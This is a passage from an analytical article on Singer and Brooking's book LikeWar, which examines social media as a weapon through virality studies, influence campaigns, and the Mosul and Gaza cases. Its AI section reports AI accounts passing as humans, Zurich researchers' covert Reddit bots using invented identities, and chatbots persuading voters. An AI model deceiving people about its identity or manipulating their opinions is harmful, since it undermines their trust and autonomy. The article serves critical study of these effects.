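# LikeWar: The Weaponization of Social Media, by P. W. Singer and Emerson T. Brooking (2018)

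## The book, its authors and its five principles

*LikeWar: The Weaponization of Social Media* is a book about the use of social media in wars and political campaigns. Its authors are P. W. Singer, an American political scientist who writes about new military technology, and Emerson T. Brooking, an American defence analyst. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published it in October 2018. Singer and Brooking argue that Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and similar services have become a battlefield where armies, governments, gangs, terrorists and politicians compete for public attention, and that the winners gain something offline, such as a city or an election. They call such a contest a "LikeWar", which they define in chapter 7 as a battle for attention with a specific objective, fought against an opponent. The objective can be to promote a candidate, gain concessions or win a war, so a LikeWar need not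 involve violence.

### The authors and the making of the book

Singer was the better known of the two in 2018. He had a Harvard doctorate in government, had directed a security research centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and had written books on private military companies, child soldiers and military robots. By then he was a strategist at New America, another think tank, and a consultant to the US military, the intelligence agencies and Hollywood. He is still at New America. P.W. Singer's *Full Site Text* (2026), a copy of his website, also lists him as a professor of practice at Arizona State University and a founder of Useful Fiction, a company that writes stories about future conflicts for military clients. He has since applied the book's ideas to new wars in articles on Ukraine in 2022 and Gaza in 2023.

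Brooking came to the book from a research fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations. In March 2019 he joined the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank that exposes online influence operations (organised attempts to change what an audience believes or does, often with the source hidden). He took leave in 2022 and 2023 to work as a cyber policy adviser at the Pentagon, where he co-wrote the 2023 Department of Defense Cyber Strategy, according to DFRLab's profile, *Emerson T. Brooking*. The lab now lists him as a former fellow. One of his last pieces there, in *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026), is about Pravda, a Russian network of websites that has published millions of articles that almost nobody reads. He thinks the articles are aimed at the software that collects training text for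 AI models, whereas the book is mostly about human users.

Singer began work in 2013, when, according to Axios' *How online propaganda weaponized social media* (2018), the topic was still largely speculative for American readers. In the acknowledgments, Singer and Brooking trace the project to "an idle conversation about social media and the future of war". The Smith Richardson Foundation helped pay for the research, and Arizona State University provided a team of young researchers.

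Singer and Brooking first set out their argument at length in *War Goes Viral* (Singer, 2016), an article that The Atlantic published online on 12 October 2016, a few weeks before the US presidential election. It opened with the hashtag that Islamic State's supporters used to publicise the group's 2014 invasion of northern Iraq, a story the book's first chapter also tells. In a passage that the USC Center on Public Diplomacy reprinted, they describe the contradiction they wanted to explain: people had long celebrated the internet for bringing them together, yet it was easy to turn into a weapon. They suggested that social media might be expanding the causes "and possibly the incidence of war", a much more cautious position than the book takes.

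After the election, the public wanted books about Russian trolls, but Singer resisted having *LikeWar* labeled as one. "Russia is just a chapter in a larger book," he told Axios.

Singer and Brooking describe five years of reading, interviews and travel. They spoke to internet pioneers, generals, viral marketers, terrorist propagandists and reality television stars, joined online fights and set traps for trolls. The endnotes run to more than a hundred pages. Still, this is the method of a reporter or historian, who collects cases and looks for what they have in common. Cases are good evidence that something happens, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens or how events would have gone without it. Most of the later disagreement about the book stems from this limitation.

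### How the platforms work

LikeWar refers throughout to a few basic mechanisms of social media. Users post material for people who have chosen to follow them. Because there is far more than anyone could read, software ranks each user's feed, putting first the posts it predicts will hold that user's interest, based largely on what people did with earlier posts. A "like" is a one-click sign of approval. A share, which Twitter called a retweet, passes the post on to the user's own followers. Either click sends a small message to another person and makes the ranking software more likely to show the post to more people. A post has gone viral when this process feeds on itself and the post spreads rapidly from user to user.

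Trending lists extend the reach further by showing the fastest-rising topics to everyone in a region or language, including people who follow none of the accounts involved. A hashtag, a word or phrase with a # in front of it, makes a topic easy for the platform to count and so easier to push onto the list.

The platforms exist to make money by selling advertising. Because they are free to use, their income depends on users' time and clicks, an arrangement known as the attention economy. As a result, *LikeWar* argues, social networks reward "not veracity but virality". The system doesn't penalize true stories, but its software doesn't measure whether a story is true. In Defense One's October 2018 interview *Winning "Like War"*, Singer compared the platforms to terrain that people built and companies run for profit.

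Anyone who can fake likes and shares can therefore fake popularity, and perhaps turn it into real popularity. A bot, an account run by software, can do this with little labour by reposting a message thousands of times, but it is poor at conversation. A sockpuppet, an account that a person runs under a false identity, takes more labour but can argue, make friends and win trust. Singer and Brooking include an American example in chapter 7, a programme that the US military's Central Command began around 2011 to develop software that would let one service member control up to ten separate false identities.

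### The five principles

At the end of chapter 1 Singer and Brooking state five core principles, which they call the foundations of the book. In their wording, with the substance of each:

1. "The internet has left adolescence." It has become the main medium of global communication, commerce and politics. The telegraph, telephone, radio and television went through a similar growth, but the internet has surpassed them because it joins individual connection to mass transmission. Half the world was not yet online in 2018, and the authors expected the effects to grow.
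2. "The internet has become a battlefield." Soldiers, spies, governments and activists now need it as much as businesses do, and they use it to wage wars without clear borders.
3. "This battlefield changes how conflicts are fought." Secrets of any consequence are nearly impossible to keep. But virality can overwhelm truth, so a skilled combatant can reshape what is known. The measure of power is "the command of attention", not physical strength or advanced hardware.
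4. "This battle changes what 'war' means." Winning online "doesn't just win the web, but wins the world". Online victories drive physical events, from celebrity feuds to elections, and war and politics have begun to fuse and to follow the same rules. A handful of Silicon Valley engineers write those rules.
5. "We're all part of this war." Each user's attention is contested territory. Everything a person watches, likes or shares helps one side at another's expense, whether or not that person knows that a conflict is going on.

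Some of these principles are easier to dispute than others. Hardly anyone would deny that the internet has matured or that armies use it. The claim about secrets is harder to accept as it stands, because Singer and Brooking write in the same chapter that too many people failed to notice Russia's online operation during the 2016 election while it was under way. Widespread smartphones may make troop movements hard to hide, but people can evidently still hide who is behind an account.

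The strongest claim is that online victories drive what happens offline. It is much harder to show that a trending hashtag changed the result of a battle or a vote than to find out whose hashtag trended, so "drive" is a strong word. The claim that every user is a participant depends on a very broad definition of "war", which several critics reject.

The other eight chapters build on these principles. Chapters 2 to 5 cover the history of the internet, the loss of secrecy, censorship and disinformation by authoritarian governments, and the business of virality. Chapters 6 and 7 cover techniques for winning attention and the conflicts in which people use them. Chapter 8 is about the power of the social media companies, and chapter 9 is about what governments, companies and users should do.

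### Netwar, the book's main ancestor

The idea of a war over what people believe, fought through computer networks, is older than social media. Singer and Brooking credit it to John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, political scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. Arquilla and Ronfeldt began studying the security implications of computer networks in 1990. The Pentagon classified a short memo of their first thoughts, but in 1993 they published an article called "Cyberwar Is Coming!"

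The article contained two ideas, cyberwar and netwar, and the one in the title became famous. In cyberwar, hackers attack machines to disable military systems or damage an economy from a distance. Netwar is an attack on beliefs, which Arquilla and Ronfeldt defined as trying to "disrupt, damage, or modify" what a population "knows" or thinks it knows about itself and the world. It could target the general public, the elite or both, and its methods included propaganda, psychological campaigns, political and cultural subversion, and interference with local media. For example, shutting down a city's power grid by hacking it is cyberwar, while persuading residents that their government plans to cut off the power is netwar.

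By the late 1990s, according to chapter 7, the armed forces had largely lost interest in netwar and turned to robots, drones and precision weapons. Activists took it up, from the Zapatista uprising in Mexico in 1994 to the Arab Spring of 2011, and terrorists and far-right groups later learned from them. Arquilla told Singer and Brooking that he and Ronfeldt had hoped for a balance between good and bad uses, but that twenty years later he saw "a greater prevalence of the darker side".

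Singer and Brooking bring the story up to date by showing that governments returned to the idea. China's military has had a policy of "three warfares" (psychological, legal and public opinion) since 2003, and Britain set up the 77th Brigade, with 1,500 soldiers, for information work in 2015. They also make a claim of their own, that domestic politics has come to resemble netwar, with candidates and activists using the same tactics as hostile states and sometimes working alongside them. They call this a second revolution. Finally, they give a large role to the companies whose ranking software determines which messages spread, a role nobody could have described in 1993.

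Singer and Brooking define LikeWar by attention, whereas Arquilla and Ronfeldt defined netwar by its effect on what people believe, a further change that Singer and Brooking do not dwell on. Attention is far easier to measure, since the platforms count it, and a message that nobody sees cannot persuade anyone. But people also look at things they disbelieve and share things to mock them. Singer and Brooking themselves recall in chapter 1 that the most popular radio station in Britain during the Blitz was a Nazi propaganda station, because the British enjoyed laughing at it. A count of likes therefore does not establish whether a side has won a netwar in the original sense.

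### Readers in the armed forces and government

The book found readers among the people it describes. According to P.W. Singer's website, the US Army, the US Navy, the Royal Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency have put it on their professional reading lists. The Army's website confirms its listing. Leslie (2022), in *Leader reader*, reviewed the book there as a title on the reading list of the Chief of Staff, the Army's most senior officer. Mark Leslie, a retired lieutenant colonel writing from Fort Polk in Louisiana, called it a must for every leader in the Army and gave it 4.5 "anvils" out of five. He described it as "basically a text-book" on how to run a credible information campaign, though he found the last third "slightly politically tainted".

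The Army's Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk runs a simulated internet, including social media, so that units on exercise have to deal with online opinion as well as an armed enemy. Chapter 9 describes the system, and Leslie thought it should change how military leaders regard information.

On their website for *LikeWar*, Singer and Brooking also print praise from Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency, James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, and James Stavridis, a former NATO commander. The evidence that the book influenced Congress is weaker. Singer testified to the House Armed Services Committee in February 2023, but his website lists that testimony under his work on fiction as a planning tool, not under *LikeWar*.

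Singer and Brooking also took part in the conflict they were writing about. In chapter 1 they report that investigators trying to learn how other countries had attacked the United States online asked for their advice, and that they were asked to aid the US military information operations "tasked to fight back". They name neither the investigations nor the units. The account is plausible, at least for Brooking. DFRLab's *Emerson T. Brooking named Resident Fellow at Digital Forensic Research Lab* describes him as a former adviser on information warfare to the National Security Council, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies. Such work gives an author access that an outsider lacks, but also colleagues and clients for whom "battlefield" is the natural word. The book's place on a reading list is a sign that officers found it useful, but it is not a test of the book's claims.

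### The end of early internet optimism

The most ambitious early reading of the book came from outside the armed forces. Paul Rosenzweig, a former policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, reviewed it for Lawfare, a website on national security law, in *The Death of Cyber Utopia* (Rosenzweig, 2018). He began with an argument inside the US Air Force in the mid-1990s over whether its new field was "cyber" or "information". The United States chose cyber and built its organisations around networks, firewalls and malware, while Russia and other adversaries chose information. Rosenzweig reads the book as an indictment of the American choice. He attributes that choice partly to the country's tradition of free speech, which made officials reluctant to treat ideas as something the government competes over.

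His title refers to "cyber-utopianism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that more connection would bring more harmony. The book has plenty of material on that belief and its decline. In 1968 J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, two of the thinkers behind the internet, predicted that a network open to everyone would be a boon "beyond measure". Half a century later Evan Williams, a cofounder of Twitter, said he had been wrong to expect free exchange to make the world better automatically.

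Rosenzweig goes further than Singer and Brooking. He argues that democracy assumes citizens are rational, at least collectively, and he thinks the book shows that they are not. He recalls Justice Louis Brandeis's view that the remedy for false speech is more speech, and asks what happens if true speech can no longer keep up with false speech. "What if, to put it bluntly, the First Amendment is wrong?" he writes.

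The book does not show that the public as a whole cannot reason. Its many examples of successful deception show only that many people can be fooled. The broader conclusion would require knowing how many people changed their minds and how many were unmoved, and a collection of striking cases does not supply those numbers. Rosenzweig's division between a "cyber" America and an "information" Russia is also too neat, given the Central Command programme for false identities. His one complaint is that Singer and Brooking are "long on problems but short on solutions". They do close with a list of recommendations, and the last one appeals to each user to choose carefully what to share, which suggests that they had not given up on the rationality of citizens.

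## How attention and virality are said to work as weapons

Chapters 5 and 6 of *LikeWar* explain how messages spread on social media and how combatants can make them spread. Singer and Brooking draw on dozens of studies, but several had narrower findings than the book reports. Since 2018, researchers have run much better experiments on feeds, echo chambers and persuasion by AI.

### From a click to a trend

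The process starts with money. In Veles, a Macedonian town with 25 percent unemployment, teenagers filled websites with invented stories about the 2016 US election. They relied on Facebook shares to bring in readers and earned a little advertising money from each click. An 18-year-old whom the book calls Dmitri estimated that his fifty sites drew 40 million page views in six months and made him about $60,000. He wrote for Trump's supporters because they clicked the most.

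Feeds favoured such stories because they drew clicks and shares. People also tend to associate with others like themselves, which is called homophily, so the stories spread to people inclined to believe them. According to Singer and Brooking, the best predictor of whether someone will believe and share a story is how many friends shared it first. Each share also leads the software to show that user more of the same, until a like-minded group hears mostly its own opinions. The book calls this an echo chamber.

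Repetition makes a claim even more believable. Psychologists at Yale found that people were more likely to believe a false headline if they had seen it before, even when it carried a warning. The title of their working paper, given in the book's endnotes, states that earlier exposure had "no effect on entirely implausible statements", a limit that chapter 5 leaves out. This limit fits poorly with the chapter's first example of an online echo chamber, which is people who think the earth is flat.

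A few large accounts, which Singer and Brooking call super-spreaders, have far more influence than the rest. They cite a study of 330 million users of Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, which found that about 300 accounts guided the conversation. Their American example is Pizzagate, the false story that Hillary Clinton's circle ran a child abuse ring from a Washington pizza restaurant. One of its main promoters, Jack Posobiec, had more than 100,000 followers. In December 2016 a man who believed the story walked into the restaurant with a rifle to free the children and fired at a locked door.

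People who lack a large following can fake one with a botnet, a group of bots under common control. If a few hundred bots post the same hashtag at once, they can push it onto the trending list. Real users see it there, argue about it and share it with their own followers, which makes the trend partly genuine. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Singer added that journalists decide what to cover by looking at what is trending.

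Bots can also bury a topic. In 2011 the Syrian government used them to flood its opponents' hashtags with football statistics, so people looking for news of the uprising found those instead. It is easier to believe that this use works than that the first does, because burying a topic doesn't require changing anyone's mind.

It is harder to establish how much bots achieve beyond that. In August 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica exposed a fake pro-Trump account, a second account, which had 76 followers, attacked ProPublica in its only tweet and got more than 23,000 retweets. Singer and Brooking conclude that the attack spread further than the original report. But no person sees a retweet that goes only from one bot to other bots, and they don't say how many people read the attack.

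Singer also made some of the book's claims stronger when he repeated them. The book reports that less than 1 percent of Twitter users produced a third of the conversation just before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, Singer attributed that third to "false voices". But not all very busy accounts are bots, since some belong to people who tweet all day.

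### The five tools and Junaid Hussain

Chapter 6 opens with Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who was jailed in 2012, at 18, for breaking into the emails of an assistant to Tony Blair. He became a radical in prison, left for Syria and recruited for Islamic State on Twitter. At least nine of his American converts died or were arrested, and he directed two men who attacked a community centre in Texas. By 2015 he was third on the Pentagon's list of Islamic State leaders to kill. British intelligence reportedly located him by getting him to click on a compromised link, and a drone killed him at 21.

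Singer and Brooking name five tools that win attention, whoever uses them: narrative, emotion, authenticity, community and inundation. They return to Hussain mainly to illustrate narrative and authenticity, but his career is a fair test of all five.

A narrative is a story that connects a person's experience to a larger idea of how the world works. According to the book, a good one should be simple enough to take in at once, resonate with stories the audience already knows, and contain something new. Hussain told young men that they could stay at home and play *Call of Duty*, a war video game, or come and answer the real call of duty. His message took seconds to read, while earlier recruiters had written book-length treatises. A bored teenager could imagine himself as a hero, and few people expected a jihadist to joke about video games.

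People share posts that excite them, whether by amusing, shocking or enraging them. The book ranks anger as the emotion that spreads posts best, because angry posts provoke angry replies, which are themselves new posts. Hussain mixed charm with righteous indignation, and an hour before the Texas attack he made open threats.

Authenticity, the impression that a real person is speaking, can be partly an act. LikeWar compares Hussain to the singer Taylor Swift, who wrote personal comments on her fans' Instagram pages knowing everyone else could read them. Hussain's slang and his past as a hacker were genuine, but the rifle in his profile picture was a prop.

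Community is the sense of belonging to a group set apart from everyone else. Recruits who turned back described online friendships that developed over weeks or months. One lonely young woman in Washington State, a babysitter and Sunday school teacher, said the recruiters gave her the attentive friends she had always wanted. Her grandmother stopped her from boarding the plane.

Inundation means flooding an audience with many messages, seeing which ones work and repeating those. Hussain is a poor example because he specialised in long private conversations. Islamic State as a whole did put out many messages, with more than a thousand official releases in one month from nearly fifty media offices. The book's evidence for the testing of messages comes from the website BuzzFeed and Trump's campaign. LikeWar only asserts that Islamic State learned from each round.

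The five tools describe Hussain's methods well, but it is much less clear how many people they persuaded. LikeWar says some 30,000 foreigners joined Islamic State, "urged on by" Hussain and his team, and Brooking told Knowledge at Wharton that their recruitment was a direct result of the group's online tactics. Far fewer converts are documented, and many people had other reasons to go, including friends who had already left. Another problem is that LikeWar identified the tools by looking at successes. BuzzFeed's staff knew the techniques as well as anyone and still produced dozens of failures for each hit, so a message can presumably have all five qualities and fail to spread.

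### What the studies of virality measured

The best study in chapter 5 is *The spread of true and false news online*, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated and traced how each had spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They analysed about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets that each lead back to one original tweet), involving some 3 million people.

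Falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true claims, even after the researchers allowed for the original account's age, activity and number of followers. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of retweet cascades of false claims reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The false claims also differed more from what users had seen in the previous sixty days. This suggests that people share them partly because they are new, which fits the book's rule about novelty.

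Singer and Brooking write that fake stories spread about six times faster than real ones, a figure they took from the Boston Herald. Vosoughi and colleagues found that true claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Most claims, true or false, never reach that many, so the figure describes only the few that do.

Two other results are problems for the book. First, bots sped up true and false news equally, so the advantage of falsehood came from human choices. Science News Explores' *On Twitter, fake news has greater allure than truth does* describes how the researchers found this by comparing the data with and without bot activity. Chapter 5 quotes the study and then discusses bots for ten pages without mentioning this result. Second, people who spread false news had fewer followers than people who spread true news, and Twitter had verified fewer of them. This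 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few famous accounts drive the spread of lies, though a handful of them could still matter a great deal in a case like Pizzagate.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later reanalysed the same cascades in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). A large cascade is usually deeper and broader than a small one whatever it contains, so they compared true and false cascades of the same size. Nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. They concluded that true and false news spread by much the same mechanism and differ mainly in how infectious they are, which is consistent with the earlier finding that people retweet falsehoods more.

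The book cites a study of Weibo to report that anger "traveled fastest and farthest" across 70 million messages and 200,000 users. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Anger Is More Influential Than Joy*, started with that many but kept only active users who had retweeted or mentioned each other at least thirty times, which left 9,868 people and 19,517 links. Software sorted each person's posts into anger, joy, sadness and disgust. The researchers then calculated how closely the share of angry posts matched between connected users, but they did not measure how fast anger spread.

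The correlation for anger rose to about 0.52 among the most closely connected pairs, where 1 would be a perfect match. It stayed below 0.25 for sadness and disgust, and was weak for every emotion beyond three links. Fan and colleagues inferred that anger could spread quickly. The correlation may also arise because angry people befriend each other, which is homophily again, or because friends are angry about the same event. Much of the anger on Weibo concerned food safety scandals and official bribery, which friends could have heard about separately.

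A follow-up, *Higher contagion and weaker ties mean anger spreads faster than joy* (2016), found that users had received about 2.1 percent more angry posts than usual shortly before they posted an angry one themselves. This timing is better evidence of contagion, and the effect was larger than for joy, but it is small for something the book compares to wildfire. The MIT researchers found that replies to false rumours stood out for surprise and disgust.

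The third study was a true experiment. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock altered the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people for a week by removing posts, without telling them, and reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. Singer and Brooking incorrectly say that the researchers increased the number of positive stories for some users and negative stories for others, and write that these users became "cheerier or angrier". The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about the lack of informed consent.

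The changes were tiny. People shown fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The software counted positive and negative words, so it couldn't distinguish anger from sadness, and the experiment did not confirm "the power of anger", as the book claims. People who wrote gloomier posts may also have been matching the tone of what they read without feeling any worse. The experiment did establish that a feed can influence what people write, and a tiny average effect might still matter across a billion users.

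### Goldfish, corrections and unread links

Some of the book's most quotable claims have the weakest support. LikeWar states that the average internet user's attention span fell from twelve seconds in 2000 to eight in 2015, less than a goldfish's. The endnote leads to Statistic Brain, a website that compiles statistics. The BBC journalist Simon Maybin tried to trace the figure in 2017 but found no research behind it.

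Chapter 5 also claims that correcting people often makes them "dig in their heels". Its source is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study on each side and became more convinced of their own view. The experiment presented mixed evidence on a moral issue and did not correct anyone's factual errors. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. People's beliefs tend to become more accurate when they hear the facts, though they may not change their vote.

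The book also reports that people had never clicked 59 percent of the links they shared on social media. But the study it cites found that 59 percent of a sample of links on Twitter got no clicks from anyone. The people who shared the links may still have read the articles elsewhere first.

### Later experiments on feeds and echo chambers

In 2018 nobody outside the social media companies could change what a large number of people saw and measure the result. That changed with the 2020 US election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics run such experiments on consenting users for three months.

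Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that about half of what the typical user saw came from like-minded sources, which is a strong tilt but hardly an echo chamber. When the researchers cut that material by about a third for some 23,000 people, those people's political attitudes did not measurably change. In a companion study, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on the platforms, as the book would predict, but became neither less polarised nor better informed.

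These results are strong evidence against the claim that feeds quickly turn groups into "fanatical tribes". They can't show how fifteen years of ranked feeds have affected a whole society, including its politicians and newspapers. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison was probably milder than usual.

In an experiment on X (formerly Twitter), Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that the ranking software chose for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of those the software chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest. So the book was right that ranking by engagement favours anger, though the margin was moderate. Users did not prefer the political posts that the software chose.

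Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) then tested the effect on attitudes during the 2024 campaign, using a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by around two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first feed did not move people back, apparently because they kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

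A feed can therefore change opinions somewhat, and the effect depends on the platform and what its owners promote. This supports the book's argument about the companies' power better than its argument about echo chambers.

Most people see little outright falsehood online, and exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who go looking for it, according to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of the evidence by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024). In one study of Twitter during the 2016 election, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. The totals in *LikeWar*, with their millions of shares and views, don't show this concentration. A fringe can still do harm, as it did to the staff of the pizza restaurant, but that is a different danger from the public losing its ability to tell what is true.

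### The forecast about artificial intelligence

Chapter 8 ends with a forecast about neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples. The only prediction with a date is that "within a decade" every large internet company would use neural networks to police its platform. Other networks would be used to evade them. Singer and Brooking expected convincing fake audio, images and video of events that never happened. They also expected chatbots trained on millions of conversations, which they call MADCOMs ("machine-driven communications tools"). "Soon enough", people would be unable to tell these from human users. A botnet of MADCOMs could push a topic up the rankings by holding realistic conversations with itself, and with enough personal data could write a different story for every resident of a country. Singer and Brooking leave open whether the machines used for deception will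 beat those used to detect it.

The part with a date was a safe prediction, since by late 2017 software was already catching 80 percent of the violent extremist videos that YouTube removed. The prediction about chatbots was bolder, and it came true. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character. They took the AI for the human 73 percent of the time. Around the same time, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, and members found out only when the researchers told them.

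Chatbots can also persuade people. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for a presidential candidate. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to ten points.

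Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes the models persuasive. Using personal data added little. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked, but the models that did this most persuasively were also less accurate. The book's warning about stories tailored to each citizen therefore looks misplaced, though its warning about convincing falsehoods still seems justified.

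The part of the forecast about coordinated groups of such accounts has the least evidence so far. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that AI accounts could infiltrate communities and fake a consensus with little human supervision. Like chapter 8, their paper is an argument about what the technology makes possible. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the 2024 elections. That count would miss a bot that simply argued well, but it is far from the flood of fake evidence the book expected.

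One reason may be that attention is scarce, which is the premise of the whole book. The people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a propagandist must first get strangers to listen. Chapter 8 describes hypothetical machines that pose as fellow users and must compete for attention like everyone else. It does not discuss AI assistants that people knowingly consult, which already have their users' attention.

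## Whether online attention decides armed conflicts, and whether it is war

The experiments on feeds and chatbots mostly found small changes of opinion among people living in peace. Singer and Brooking claim much larger effects for social media in wartime. They argue that online contests decide what happens on the battlefield and have themselves become a kind of war. These two claims need different evidence, because something can affect a war without being a form of war, as weather does.

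### The argument from Clausewitz

The theory comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer whose treatise *On War* has been standard reading for armies since his widow published it in the 1830s. In chapter 1, Singer and Brooking use his ideas to argue as follows:

1. War is politics by other means. It lies on the same continuum as trade and diplomacy, and its purpose is to force an enemy to do what one wants.
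2. A side wins by neutralising the enemy's "center of gravity", whatever its ability to fight depends on. This is often an army, but it can be the spirit of a people.
3. Attacks on that spirit used to take huge effort and nearly always failed. German bombing did not make Britain surrender, and American bombs and leaflets did not break North Vietnam.
4. Social media lets anyone reach an enemy's people directly, with "a smartphone and a few idle seconds".
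5. Online contests can therefore win battles, or make them unnecessary, and they belong on the same spectrum as war.

The fourth step is weak because cost was not why the leaflets failed. The United States dropped tens of millions of them, but they didn't persuade anyone, and according to the book, the North Vietnamese used them as toilet paper. Social media might persuade better, since messages can come from friends and the sender can see what works, but only actual cases can show whether it does.

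The last step of the argument also doesn't follow from the first. Trade and diplomacy are on Clausewitz's continuum too, but he didn't call them war, which he distinguished by its use of force.

### Mosul in 2014

The book's main case is the fall of Mosul, Iraq's second city, to Islamic State in June 2014. "The invasion was launched with a hashtag," Singer and Brooking write. In their account, #AllEyesOnISIS became the top trend on Arabic Twitter and brought threats and execution videos to the defenders' phones. The garrison had 25,000 men on paper, but many had deserted, and corrupt officers had invented others to collect their pay. The roughly 10,000 who were actually there began asking each other whether to fight or flee, and thousands left. When 1,500 attackers reached the outskirts, only a handful of defenders remained.

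The hashtag can't have caused Mosul's fall, because it came afterward. The city fell on 9 and 10 June. Shiraz Maher and Joseph Carter of King's College London tracked the hashtag for *Analyzing the ISIS "Twitter Storm"* (2014) and found that a supporter had announced it the following week, ahead of a planned burst of tweets on 20 June. It was the English counterpart of a larger Arabic campaign. Users posted it about 31,500 times in 24 hours, and fifty accounts sent a fifth of those tweets. Maher and Carter did not try to measure the tweets' effect on soldiers, and nobody else appears to have measured it either.

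Singer and Brooking's endnote for the trending claim cites an article by the extremism researcher J.M. Berger, *How ISIS Games Twitter* (2014), which doesn't name the hashtag. The article describes a different campaign that did coincide with the attack. Supporters had installed an app that let Islamic State tweet from their accounts, and it sent almost 40,000 tweets in one day as fighters entered Mosul. A few days later the app filled Twitter searches for "Baghdad" with a picture of a jihadist and the words "We are coming, Baghdad", but the city did not fall.

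Some of Mosul's defenders were still there when the enemy arrived, and Parker, Coles and Salman (2014), who investigated the defeat for Reuters, describe more than three days of fighting. The attackers came in convoys of pickup trucks and shot their way through the checkpoints early on 6 June, hoping to hold one neighbourhood for a few hours. The brigade in their path had about 500 of its 2,500 men present. The army had sent its tanks to another province, and the prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, twice turned down Kurdish reinforcements. Many Sunni residents hated the Shia-led security forces and welcomed the attackers, whose numbers grew to more than 2,000.

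On the afternoon of 9 June, a bomb in a water tanker exploded at the hotel where the police were holding off the attackers. That evening the two most senior generals drove across the river. Soldiers assumed their leaders had fled, and most of a division deserted within hours.

Parker and colleagues do not mention social media in their account of the battle. Singer and Brooking cite that account for the size of the garrison, so they had its explanation available to them. They name several of the same causes, including unpaid soldiers, soldiers who existed only on paper, and distrust between Sunnis and Shias, but then attribute Islamic State's success to its being "very good at social media". In a review of the research, *Factors Behind the Fall of Mosul to ISIL (Daesh) in 2014*, Strachan (2017) put sectarian policies first among the causes, but she warned that the literature was small and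 consisted largely of opinion pieces.

Fear surely played some part. In a passage reprinted by The Dish (2014), the journalist Patrick Kingsley reported that June that Iraqis believed the Islamic State's execution videos had helped make soldiers run. One of the people he quoted supported the group and had an obvious reason to say so. The videos are still a much better explanation than the hashtag, because they were circulating before the attack. But armies also panicked before smartphones. In March 1975 an order to withdraw from South Vietnam's Central Highlands turned into a rout, and the country lost its northern provinces within weeks. Singer and Brooking themselves compare Mosul to the collapse of France in 1940.

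The attention later hurt Islamic State. After it released videos of the murders of two American journalists, a Washington Post and ABC News poll in September 2014 found that 71 percent of Americans supported air strikes in Iraq, up from 45 percent in June. American aircraft helped the Iraqi army retake Mosul in 2017, after nine months of street fighting.

### Gaza in 2012 and 2014

The evidence from Gaza is better because someone measured how online support affected the fighting. On 14 November 2012 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) killed Ahmed al-Jabari, a Hamas commander, in a drone strike. They announced the operation on Twitter and posted a video of his death, which has nearly 5 million views. For eight days the IDF and Hamas taunted each other online while they fought. Singer and Brooking write that a surge of support for Hamas on Twitter "more than halved" the rate of Israel's air strikes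 and led to a similar jump in Israel's propaganda.

Their source is the political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff, who recorded in *Does Social Media Influence Conflict?* (2018) what each side did during all 179 hours of the conflict and the support each had from social media users abroad. He drew on hundreds of thousands of tweets and on liveblogs of the fighting, according to American University's *New Research Reveals Influence of Social Media on Modern Warfare* (2016).

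He analysed them with a Bayesian structural vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each quantity, such as the intensity of Israeli attacks, depends on its own recent values and those of all the others. The researcher adds assumptions about which quantities can affect each other within the same hour. The model can then estimate what usually follows an unexpected change, such as how Israeli attacks differ from the forecast after a surprise rise in support for Hamas. "Bayesian" means that the estimates combine the data with prior assumptions about which values are plausible.

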